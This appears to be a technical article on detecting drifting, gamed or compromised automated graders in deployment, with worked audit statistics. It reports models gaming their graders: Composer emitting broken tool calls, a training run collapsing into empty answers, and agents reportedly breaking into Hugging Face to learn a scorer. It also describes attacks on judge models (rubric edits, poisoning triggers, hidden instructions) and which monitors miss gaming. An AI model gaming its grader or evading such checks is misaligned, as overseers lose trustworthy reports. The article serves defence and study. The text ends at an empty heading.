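# Detecting compromised or gamed automated graders during deployment

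## Automated graders and the ways they become unreliable

An automated grader is a program or model that scores the output of another system. Some graders are large language models (LLMs) that read an answer and return a mark or a preference, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Others are reward models, which developers train to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Verifiers are simpler and compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. Developers use graders because human reading is slow and expensive, though human raters still do the same work in many places. Here, "feedback source" means a grader or a human rater, and "graded system" means the model or product whose outputs the source scores.

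The most important grader error here is the false accept, in which the grader passes a wrong output as right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the example of code that passes every available test but fails on inputs the tests leave out. Almost every grader makes some false accepts, so a lasting increase in their number is more important than the discovery of a single one.

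Suppose a grader accepts 10,000 answers a day, and its operators randomly select 1% of these, or 100 a day, for audit, an independent check by someone or something more trustworthy than the grader. When the grader is working normally, 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong. After it is compromised, 15% are wrong, so daily false accepts rise from 500 to 1,500. ("Compromised" here means any lasting loss of reliability, whatever the cause. A narrower sense is explained below.) The operators can detect this change only through the audits, where the number of errors found each day rises from about five to about fifteen, varying by a few due to chance.

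### Where the verdicts go

Grading continues after a product ships. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, keeps training its coding model, Composer, on what users do with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company serves a version of the model, converts users' reactions into reward signals, and adjusts the model's weights. Cursor can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, it runs automated evaluations on the new version to check for significant regressions. Automated scores therefore shape what the model learns and help decide whether the new version is released.

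A second use of automated graders is monitoring product quality. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) treats as standard a set-up in which a judge model scores each interaction with a product, a dashboard tracks the rolling average, and an alert pages an engineer when the average falls. This works only if the judge stays the same from week to week. Graders also rank models on public leaderboards. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of AlpacaEval, which has used GPT-4 as its judge, and notes that a corrupt judge harms the users who choose a model by its rank.

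The harm from a bad verdict depends on where the verdict is used. On a dashboard, it may cause an unnecessary rollback, which the team can undo. In training, it affects the next model's weights, and correcting the grader afterwards does not remove that effect.

### Drift, gaming and compromise

**Drift** is a change in how the grader scores that happens without anyone intending harm. Judge models are often accessed through another company's interface, and drift usually occurs because that company replaces the model version or alters its instructions, which it can do without telling anyone. Li tested a real replacement of one Gemini model with another and found that it raised scores slightly, by 0.03 to 0.07 on a normalised scale from 0 to 1. Only the judge had changed. The product was the same, and so was Li's anchor set, a fixed collection of items with fixed human labels that the current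 judge rescores at intervals.

A team is more likely to notice its automated judge becoming stricter than becoming more lenient. A stricter judge lowers the average score and triggers an alert, and the team may then roll back a healthy product. A more lenient judge raises the average, which triggers no alert and can hide a real decline in the product.

**Gaming** needs no change in the grader at all. The graded system earns verdicts it does not deserve by exploiting errors that were there from the start. Composer offers an example from a deployed product. The model has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor's training pipeline originally threw away any example in which the call was invalid. A broken call on a task that the model was likely to fail therefore never brought a negative reward, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on such tasks. Jackson and colleagues fixed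 this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Until that fix the reward rule had stayed the same; the model's behaviour had moved towards the gap in it. (Training runs in which a model exploits its grader have a literature of their own.)

Moya and colleagues analyze a verifier that stays fixed and accepts every correct answer. For any question, it accepts the set of correct answers and a set of wrong answers that it mistakes for correct ones. Training doesn't change either set, only how often the model produces answers from each. If *p* is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 5% to 40%, correct answers fall from 57% of the output to 48%. The training chart plots only *p*, so the model appears to improve steadily.

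The audits in the example of the 10,000 answers estimate *q*. Their estimate can therefore rise from 5% to 15% without any change in the grader, if the graded system sends it more of the wrong answers that it has always accepted.

**Compromise**, in the narrow sense, means that an adversary controls or influences the feedback source. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary who can edit only the rubric (the written criteria that a judge model follows), not the judge's weights or the answers it scores. The edited rubric must also preserve the judge's agreement with human labels on the benchmark that its owners use to approve rubrics. Ding and colleagues still found edits that cut accuracy in a different domain, by up to 9.5% on judgements of helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness. When they trained models on the resulting preference labels, the bias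 carried over into the models' behaviour.

Tong and colleagues assumed an adversary who can add material to the judge's training data. With 1% of the data poisoned, a hidden trigger tripled the score of the adversary's answers. The attack aims to leave all other verdicts normal, and they count it as stealthy only if the judge's agreement with a reference model on clean answers does not change.

Compromise is intentional and drift is not, but you can't tell them apart by intent from scores alone. A well-meaning colleague who tidied up a rubric could do the same damage as an adversary. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the model that rewrote the rubrics had no information about the purpose and was instructed to improve them. The distinction still matters because an adversary, unlike a version update, can study the monitoring and work around it.

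The type of failure also affects which checks are useful. Rescoring an anchor set will reveal drift if the anchors resemble the work where the scoring has changed. It will not detect gaming, because the grader would score those items as it did before. It may also miss the effects of a rubric like Ding and colleagues' if the anchors come from the benchmark on which the adversary preserved performance. Random audits of accepted answers can detect all three failures if the rate of false accepts changes, but they cannot identify which one occurred. Human raters can fail in the same ways.

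### How easily graders fail

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) gives evidence that strong judge models are not robust. It describes a run that collapsed while a model was being trained against a judge. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), mostly stock phrases that usually introduce a solution, with no solution after them. The judge kept rewarding these answers, even though it was given the correct answer each time and only had to compare the two.

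Zhao and colleagues gave ten contentless replies, some of them a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On a set covering many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 stayed below 1%, though o1 accepted one phrase about 11% of the time on another set. The researchers also retrained two smaller models on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong, and the retrained models accepted almost none of the ten replies.

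Those results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and for a vulnerability that was fairly easy to fix once found. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader view, surveying 45 works selected from 863. The survey is not exhaustive, because it included a preprint only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations. It divides attacks on judges into those that corrupt the judge beforehand, through its training data or rubric, and those that work through the text it has to score. The second kind includes instructions hidden in an answer, short phrases that raise the score of almost any text, and unusual characters that disrupt how the model splits up words.

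Attack success rates are high but vary widely. In experiments by Maloyan and Namiot that the survey summarises, hidden instructions worked 50% to 68% of the time on average against open models and 27% to 44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, while attackers evaded each individual defence in 32% to 67% of attempts. A benchmark of 15 attack methods on 12 models found that the choice of prompt template alone could change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so an operator who rewrites the judge's prompt may change its resistance to attack without meaning to. Most of the judges in the survey are one or two generations old, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight, but the types of attack are likely to stay relevant for longer.

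Newer work still finds automated graders unreliable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested the judges that researchers use to decide whether an attack has made a model produce harmful text, comparing their verdicts with human majority votes on 596 completions. Before any attack on the judges, three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful completions. Under attack, judges changed their verdicts on texts that were still harmful. Two annotators checked 80 of these reversals and found the harmful content intact in every one. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges of images are also highly vulnerable to attacks that inflate scores.

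The pressure can also come from the graded system itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by the outside evaluator METR, found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

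A success rate of 60% means that an attack works in 60% of attempts. The experiments do not measure how often anyone attempts an attack, or how often graders make mistakes when nobody does, so none of these figures is the rate at which graders become unreliable in ordinary use.

### The decision and its vocabulary

The operators of a grader must repeatedly decide, from the evidence so far, whether to keep trusting it. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the shift in outlook this requires, from asking whether a given answer is good to asking whether the deployed system's behaviour has changed. Statisticians call the unknown moment of change the change point. A monitoring rule specifies when the incoming evidence should trigger an alarm, which signals the operators to stop relying on the grader, at least until someone has investigated.

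A simple rule for the 10,000-answer grader would be to raise an alarm on any day when at least ten of the 100 audits find an error. A **false alarm** is an alarm while the grader is healthy. If the audits are correct and independent of each other, chance will cause a false alarm on 2.8% of healthy days, or roughly once every five weeks. A **missed detection** is a day without an alarm when the grader is compromised. A compromised grader will produce nine or fewer audited errors, and therefore no alarm, on 5.5% of days. Raising the threshold from ten errors to twelve reduces false alarms to about one every eight months but increases missed detections to 16% of days. With 100 audits a day and this kind of rule, no change to the threshold reduces both false alarms and missed detections.

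When a grader stays unreliable, a missed detection usually only delays the alarm, because the same grader is checked again the next day. **Detection delay** is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm. A delay of 200 audits is two days here, during which a compromised grader lets through 2,000 more wrong answers than a healthy one would.

Comparing the error count with a threshold discards some information, since nine errors and no errors lead to the same decision. The **likelihood ratio** keeps this information. It is how many times more probable the data are if the source is compromised than if it is healthy. Each audit that finds an error multiplies the ratio by 3, because the probability of an error is 15% if the source is compromised and 5% if it is healthy. Each audit that finds a correct answer multiplies it by 85/95, or about 0.89. A day with five errors gives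 a ratio of about 1 to 160, which is strong evidence that the source is healthy. Fifteen errors give about 1,100 to 1 in favour of compromise. Ten errors give only 2.7 to 1, which is close to no evidence, even though ten is double the normal count.

Whether a ratio of 1,100 to 1 is conclusive depends on the **base rate**, which is how often sources become compromised per unit of time or, in a pool of them, what share is compromised. Suppose a grader is picked at random from a large pool of graders like this one, and its first 100 audits find fifteen errors. If one grader in 100 in the pool is compromised, the probability that the chosen grader is compromised is 92%. The probability is 53% if one in 1,000 is compromised, and about 1% if one in 100,000 is. Operators usually have very little data from which to estimate the base rate. A team that has run one grader for six months may have seen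 one failure or none, and a failure may have gone unnoticed.

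## Getting evidence from outside the grader

Suppose that the system behind the 10,000 daily acceptances submits 14,500 answers a day, and that the grader accepts every correct one. On a healthy day, 9,500 answers are correct and 5,000 are wrong, and the grader accepts 500 of the wrong ones. After the failure, 8,500 are correct and 6,000 are wrong, and the grader accepts 1,500 of the wrong ones. The grader's log contains 10,000 acceptances and 4,500 rejections on both days, so counting verdicts cannot reveal the failure.

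### Why verdicts cannot expose false accepts

A more detailed log does not help. Moya and colleagues prove this for a log that records every question, answer and verdict from a training run, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. The log omits only information about correctness that does not come from the verifier.

The proof uses assignments of correctness. Each assignment is a complete list marking every possible answer to every question as right or wrong, and only one assignment is true. An assignment is compatible with the verifier if it marks as wrong every answer the verifier rejects. It may mark accepted answers either way, so one compatible assignment marks them all as right, and many others mark some of them as wrong.

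Proposition 4.1 compares two of these assignments. Under A, every accepted answer is right, while under B, the verifier sometimes accepts a wrong answer from the model. Suppose the same training is run once under each assignment, with the same starting model and random draws. Both runs pick the same first question, and the model gives the same answer. The verifier returns the same verdict, because its verdict depends on the answer and not on which assignment is true. The training procedure then makes the same update, so both runs reach the second step with identical logs. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the logs never diverge.

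A monitor that uses only the log must therefore produce the same output in both worlds. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false under A, and if it doesn't, it misses the errors under B. When training or the monitor involves randomness, the same argument holds for each set of random draws, and averaging over the draws shows that the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

The argument applies to any two compatible assignments, including one in which 5% of accepted answers are wrong and one in which 15% are. A monitor that raises an alarm on 2.8% of healthy days would also raise one on 2.8% of bad days. Each verdict multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1, so the ratio is still 1 after a year of verdicts.

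Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not reveal which ones. Moya and colleagues show this by taking an assignment that contains errors and swapping right and wrong among the accepted answers. The new assignment is also compatible and contains errors. Any label a monitor gives an accepted answer is correct under one assignment and incorrect under the other, so the monitor is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

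They also built a case where the gap is extreme. A small language model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right but the earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers designed the task to invite this failure, so the result doesn't indicate how common such gaps are.

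### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but dropping this assumption does not make detection possible. If rejected answers might also be right, more assignments are compatible with the verdicts, and these still include the pairs that no monitor can distinguish.

The assumption that nobody has other information about correctness is far more important. Someone who understands the task can rule out assignments by reading the answers. In the collapsed training run that Zhao and colleagues described, the verdicts looked excellent, but anyone who read the answers could see at once that they contained no solutions. Moya and colleagues' result means that a monitor needs some knowledge of correctness from outside the verdicts to have a guaranteed advantage. They do not claim that every monitor fails on every task.

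The analysis also assumes that the verifier stays fixed, which excludes drift and most kinds of compromise. A change in the grader may show up in its log, for example as a jump in the share of answers it accepts. But a jump could mean either that the grader became more lenient or that the answers improved. The grader can also change without any jump, as in the example of the 14,500 answers.

### Corrupted reward channels

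The problem is older than language-model graders. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn by trial and error from a reward signal that may be wrong. In its model, each state (situation) has a true reward, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

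Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy. A strategy's regret is the amount of true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the truth. The proof pairs each world with a second one, in which a state whose true reward was *r* has a true reward of 1 − *r*. The second world's corruption function undoes this change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and cannot find out which one it is in. Over *t* steps, the true rewards that a strategy earns in the two worlds add up to *t*, so a strategy that does well in one must do badly in the other. Moya and colleagues' proof has the same structure, with correctness in place of reward.

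Everitt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to ordinary agents learning a state's reward only while in that state, so if the state inflates its own reward, the agent gets no evidence of this. They propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state from outside that state. Occasional careful human evaluation is one form of this, and auditing a grader works the same way.

With decoupled feedback, an agent can learn a state's true reward if it observes that reward from at least one place known to be free of corruption. It can also learn it from more than 2*q* places if at most *q* of them are corrupt, because the majority must then be right. Without such a limit on corruption, the agent can't distinguish a world where every observation is corrupt in a consistent way from one with no corruption. Operators of graders likewise need either one reference they have good reason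 to trust, or several references when they know that most are sound.

### What one verified record can settle

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) describes a small game that illustrates the step from verdicts to outside evidence. A player chooses between two options, M and W. One earns a point each round and the other earns nothing. The player never sees the points, only a source's report of them. For the first four rounds, the source accurately reports that M earns a point and W does not. From then on, M and W might trade payouts, and the source might begin to lie by inverting each report. Either change can occur with or without the other, and it is also possible that nothing changes.

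Suppose that from round 5 the player receives reports that W pays and M does not. Either the payouts were swapped and the source is honest, or the payouts are unchanged and the source is lying. The reports are identical in both cases, and further rounds will not distinguish them. If the reports do not flip, the player still cannot tell whether nothing changed or the payouts were swapped and the source is lying.

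One verified record, an independent statement of how many points a single round really earned, can show whether the source is lying. In round 5, the player chose M, the source reported 0 points, and the record confirms that M earned 0, so the source was honest in that round. Under the rules, a source that starts lying lies in every later round, so this source has been honest throughout and the point values have swapped. If the record had shown 1 point, the source would be lying.

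Nik Khah gave these histories, with the record and the rules, to three language models and asked each whether the source was honest. The models identified a lying source 93% to 100% of the time but were much worse at recognizing an honest one. Qwen2.5 72B labeled an honest source as lying 38% of the time when nothing had changed and 58% of the time when the payouts had swapped. The corresponding figures were 26% and 48% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 16% and 24% for Qwen2.5 32B.

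The models understood the text. In cases where nothing had changed, they answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the prompt stated outright what had happened. But their verdicts on honest sources depended on irrelevant details. The two Qwen models' accuracy fell by 24 to 35 percentage points when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5, and Llama's fell by 21 to 32 points when the later of the two answer letters stood for "honest". When nothing had changed, the 72B model's accuracy ranged from 38% to 81% depending on how the same histories were worded.

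Nik Khah acknowledges that this evidence is limited. Before the runs, he set rules for when to discount a result. Applied strictly, they discount both figures for Llama and the 58% for Qwen2.5 72B, so the main claim rests on the 38%. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, and they might do better if they could reason first. The test covered three models from two families on one set of 64 generated games, and he makes no claim about larger models. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages may not reflect how current systems perform.

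Even so, the result shows how an unbalanced diagnostician can mislead operators. If a model always catches a lying source but also accuses 38% of honest ones, an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That is less than the factor of 3 from a single audited error in the 10,000-answer example. If one source in 100 is lying, an accusation raises the probability from 1% to less than 3%. Operators can avoid the problem here, because one line of ordinary code can check whether a report matches a verified result.

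### Four outside references

Operators can get outside evidence by auditing randomly chosen live verdicts, rescoring an anchor set, running a second grader on the same answers, or planting items whose correct verdicts they already know. Each method reveals different failures.

| Reference | Drift | Gaming | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor set | Yes, if the anchors resemble the work where scoring has changed | No | Only if it alters verdicts on the anchors |
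| Planted items | Yes, if the items resemble the work where scoring has changed | No, though they can show that a known gap is open | Only if it alters verdicts on the planted items |
| Second grader | Yes, unless both graders change together | Only through errors the graders do not share | Only if it affects the graders differently |
| Random audits of accepted answers | Yes, if the share of false accepts changes | Yes, if the share of false accepts changes | Yes, but slowly if it affects few answers |

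**Anchor sets.** An anchor set cannot detect gaming, however large it is and however often the grader rescores it. Li proves that a change in the graded system cannot affect the result of rescoring an anchor, which depends only on the item, its human label and the current judge. Li treats this as an advantage, because a shift in the anchor scores then indicates a change in the judge, not in the graded system. But because the anchors never come from the graded system, false accepts could rise from 500 a day to 1,500 without changing the anchor results. A monitor that uses only the anchors, like one that uses only the verdicts, detects gaming no more often than it raises false alarms.

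Adding recent answers from the graded system to the anchor set solves this only on the day someone labels them, and that labelling is itself an audit. Once the labels are frozen, the new anchors show only how the system used to behave.

As Li notes, the labels in an anchor set can become outdated if the standard for a good answer changes. Li's method also pools anchors from all topics, so it is worse at detecting a judge that has drifted on only one, such as code.

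**Planted items.** Operators can write answers they know to be wrong and mix them into the live stream. Unlike anchors, these items pass through the same pipeline as real work, and operators can replace them often, so they are harder for an adversary to recognise. Operators have to remove any items the grader accepts so that they don't reach users or training data.

Planted items have the same weakness as anchors because the operators, not the graded system, write them. In the example, the healthy grader accepts 500 of 5,000 wrong answers (10%), and after the failure it accepts 1,500 of 6,000 (25%). Suppose the operators plant 100 wrong answers a day that are about as hard to catch as the system's usual mistakes. If the grader has become more lenient toward wrong answers in general, it will accept about 25 of the planted answers instead of 10, and the change will be obvious. If the grader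 hasn't changed but the system has learned which wrong answers get through, the grader will still accept about 10, because gaming changes the answers the system sends and not the planted ones.

The operators could test the grader by submitting a copy of a trick they have already seen the system use. If the grader accepts the copy, they learn that the trick still works, but not how often the system uses it. They also learn nothing about tricks they have not thought of.

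Scoring the same live answers with a second grader can reveal some gaming, because the two graders may disagree about a gamed answer. Disagreements can't reveal a wrong answer that both graders accept. The pair can be treated as a single verifier that accepts an answer only when both graders do. Moya and colleagues' proof then applies to the pair, so no analysis of the two sets of verdicts is guaranteed to expose the errors the graders share.

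Language models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

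Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and two judges to about 1.4. Choosing the second grader from another company does not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

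These values may not apply to a grader like the one in the example. Kohli's judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, many of which also divided the human annotators, whereas the healthy grader is wrong on 5% of the answers it accepts. But any overlap in errors hides some false accepts from monitoring. If gaming adds 1,000 false accepts a day and the second grader also accepts 600 of them, only 400 show up as disagreements. Using the second grader's verdicts in training would make this worse, because it would reward the system for finding wrong answers that both graders accept, so disagreements could fall while false accepts continued to rise.

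Random audits can detect gaming because they check the graded system's current answers and don't rely on the grader to judge whether those answers are correct. In Moya and colleagues' terms, each audit rules out every assignment that disagrees with its result. In their digit task, correctness rose to 95.2% when training corrected the model using audits that covered a quarter of the accepted answers and were never wrong.

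The operators need random selection to generalise from 100 audits to 10,000 acceptances, and every accepted answer must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If they never audit answers in a particular language, false accepts in that language can increase without affecting the estimate.

Audits have other gaps. If a hidden trigger affects only ten answers a day, a 1% audit rate will catch one of them every ten days on average. Auditing only accepted answers will miss a grader that has started to reject good work, so operators who care about that need to audit some rejections too. If the auditor is another language model, it may share the grader's errors and miss them, just as a second grader would.

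A single audit of a real grader is also much weaker evidence than the verified record in Nik Khah's game. One record was enough there because a lying source lied every time. Even the compromised grader in the example of the 10,000 answers is right about 85% of the answers it accepts, so operators need many audits to decide whether a grader is compromised.

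## Choosing what to measure and how many verdicts to audit

The 100 daily audits in the running example estimate *q*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which rises from 5% to 15% when the grader fails. The estimate varies by chance, with a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true value) of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*) for *n* audits. For 100 audits of a healthy grader, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a ten-point rise usually shows within a day.

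Smaller rises take many more audits to detect. The table gives the approximate number needed for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching the rise.

| *q* after the failure | Extra wrong answers accepted per day | Audits needed | Time at 100 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,000 | 70 | Under a day |
| 10% | 500 | 220 | 2 days |
| 7% | 200 | 1,200 | 12 days |
| 6% | 100 | 4,400 | 44 days |

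These figures assume a single test on a date fixed in advance, so operators who test every day need stronger evidence. Detecting a rise half as large takes three or four times as many audits, so operators must decide how small a rise matters before choosing how many verdicts to audit. The same problem arises in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which compares two versions of an agent. Without help from a judge model, detecting a five-point difference between two similar versions would take 778 audited tasks, more than either of the paper's task pools contained.

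### What to count

"False-accept rate" can mean either the share of accepted answers that are wrong or the share of wrong answers that are accepted. *KernelAudit* (2026), a study of programs that check AI-written code for graphics chips, reports both. On a healthy day, 500 of the 10,000 answers the grader accepts are wrong, so the first rate is 5%. The grader receives 5,000 wrong answers in total, so the second rate is 10%.

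The first rate is *q*. Operators can use it to judge how far to trust an accepted answer, and they can estimate it from accepted answers alone. But it also rises when the graded system gets worse. If the system submitted 10,000 wrong answers a day instead of 5,000, and the grader still accepted 10% of them, *q* would rise to 9.5%. The second rate would stay at 10%, but to estimate it, operators would have to audit rejected answers too, unless the grader never rejects a correct one.

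When some audits end without a clear result, *KernelAudit* calculates the error rate twice, first counting every unresolved case as right and then counting every one as wrong. If auditors find five errors in 100 answers and cannot decide about four others, the error rate in the sample is between 5% and 9%.

Operators could instead track agreement (the share of answers on which the grader and auditor give the same verdict) or the signed gap (the grader's average score minus the auditor's). If they audit only accepted answers and verdicts are pass or fail, the choice makes no difference, because the signed gap and the rate of disagreement both equal *q*. The measures differ when audits include rejected answers or when the grader scores on a scale.

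Opposite errors cancel in the signed gap. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that checked recommended titles against a catalogue made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which produced a gap of only −0.040. Agreement counts every error but ignores its direction, so if a grader stopped rejecting 500 good answers and started accepting 500 more bad ones, its agreement would not change.

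Li's data on changed judges contain both patterns. When one Gemini model replaced another, the average mark for correctness fell by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models gave the same mark on only 70% of answers. When Li gave the original model a stricter prompt, marks for complexity matched on 77.5% of answers, but their average fell by 0.043. Where false accepts cause the harm, *q* is the better trigger for an alarm, and the other two measures are more useful for working out what changed.

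### Which changes should raise an alarm

A one-sided test checks only whether *q* has risen, while a two-sided test also checks whether it has fallen. One-sided testing is the natural choice for false accepts, but unusually few errors are also worth investigating. A healthy grader produces 100 audits with no errors on 0.6% of days. If this happens repeatedly, the grader may have become stricter, or the auditors may have stopped checking properly. Triggering an alarm at zero errors as well as at ten or more raises false alarms only slightly, from 2.8% of days to 3.4%.

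The test also needs a tolerance, a rise in *q* that the operators have decided to ignore. Without one, any trivial change will trigger an alarm once there is enough data. After a year of audits the standard error is 0.11 points, so an increase in *q* from 5% to 5.5% would be easy to detect, though few teams would abandon a grader over it. The healthy rate is also an estimate, and 400 audits would only place it between about 3% and 7%.

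Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, allow for both problems. They calculate a lower bound on the error rate since monitoring began and an upper bound on the rate before deployment, and raise an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. Li uses a tolerance of 0.05 on scores from 0 to 1, and *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends an alert when results on fixed test cases move more than 5% from their baseline. A tolerance of five points would be too loose for the grader in the example, because it would allow false accepts to double. A tolerance of two points would allow 200 extra wrong answers a day.

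Zhang and colleagues' rule averages errors over the whole monitoring period, so it is slow to detect a change in a grader that has run for a long time. Suppose *q* jumps from 5% to 15% after 300 healthy days. The average then takes 75 days to pass 7%, even if the operators know every error rate exactly. If the same jump comes after 30 healthy days, the average passes 7% in about eight days. A long-lived grader therefore needs a statistic that gives less weight to older data.

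### Random audits and unequal chances

Audits have to be random, but answers can have different chances of selection. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 accepted answers are code, and the operators audit 50 of those and 50 of the rest. They find seven errors in the code and two elsewhere. The raw error rate of 9% is one error short of the alarm, but it is misleading because code makes up half of the audits and only a tenth of the answers.

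Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting an answer that had probability *π* of selection as 1/*π* answers. Each audited piece of code had a 1 in 20 chance of selection and counts as 20 answers, and each other audited answer had a 1 in 180 chance and counts as 180. The weighted number of errors is 7 × 20 + 2 × 180 = 500, so the estimate of *q* is 5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting to combine human audits with the judgements of language models.

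The method works only if the operators know *π*. When auditors choose answers that look suspicious, or that users have complained about, nobody knows how likely any given answer was to be selected, so no weighting can correct the estimate. Very small probabilities also cause a problem, because one more error outside the code would count as 180 errors and raise the estimate by 1.8 points. Gao and colleagues therefore set a minimum audit probability for every item.

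*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) also sets a minimum audit probability. Above that minimum, it makes the probability proportional to √(*m*(1 − *m*)), where *m* is the expected rate for that type of answer, so answers whose correctness is hardest to predict get more audits. If *m* is 14% for code and 4% for everything else, the best split of 100 audits is about 16 for code and 84 for the rest. This barely reduces the standard error, which is 2.1 points, against 2.2 if every answer has an equal chance of being audited and 2.5 with the 50–50 split. In the paper's simulations, equal chances gave a variance only 7.7% above that of the best possible allocation. Extra audits of code are worthwhile if the operators want to know the rate for code, but they do little to improve the estimate of the overall rate.

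### When the auditors make mistakes

Even expert auditors disagree. The *Scoping Review* cites a medical benchmark on which agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

Let the auditors' sensitivity be the probability that they flag a wrong answer, and their specificity the probability that they pass a right one. The share of audits that report an error is then

*p* = sensitivity × *q* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *q*).

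Solving for *q* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

*q* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way to correct a judge model's verdicts, and the same algebra applies to auditors.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. As a realistic case, suppose the auditors in the running example have the same sensitivity and specificity. Among 100 answers from a healthy grader, they flag about 4.4 of the five wrong ones and wrongly flag about 3.0 of the 95 right ones. The reported error rate is 7.4%, and two in five flags are mistakes. The alarm at ten errors would go off on 20% of healthy days instead of 2.8%.

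After the failure, the auditors report 15.8%. The correction recovers the true rates, 5% from the reported 7.4% and 15% from the reported 15.8%. It matters most when the true rate is low, and would hardly change a reported rate of 20%.

Operators who only want to detect a change can skip the correction if they measured the healthy rate with the same auditors. The comparison is still fair, but slightly weaker because the gap between the healthy and compromised rates shrinks from 10 points to 8.4. Either method can mislead if the auditors change. If their specificity fell to 90%, they would report errors in 13.9% of a healthy grader's accepted answers, and a correction based on the old specificity would still give an estimate of 12.7% for *q*. To notice this, the operators need someone more reliable to recheck some audits, including some that found no error.

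The correction also needs enough labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity on one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, the formula divides by 0.3, which more than triples any chance error in *p*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose calibration labels that narrows it.

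No formula can recover the true defect rate when a checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which an automated check reported no defects, so the corrected rate was zero or less, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Measuring the grader's sensitivity and specificity once and using them to correct all later verdicts, without further audits, can leave a large bias. Ameur and colleagues tested this kind of correction on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, where the judge's errors depended on what each agent did. Applying one pair of error rates to every agent left a bias of up to 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1, and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Estimates that used fresh random audits had a bias below 0.003.

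### Adding a cheap score for every answer

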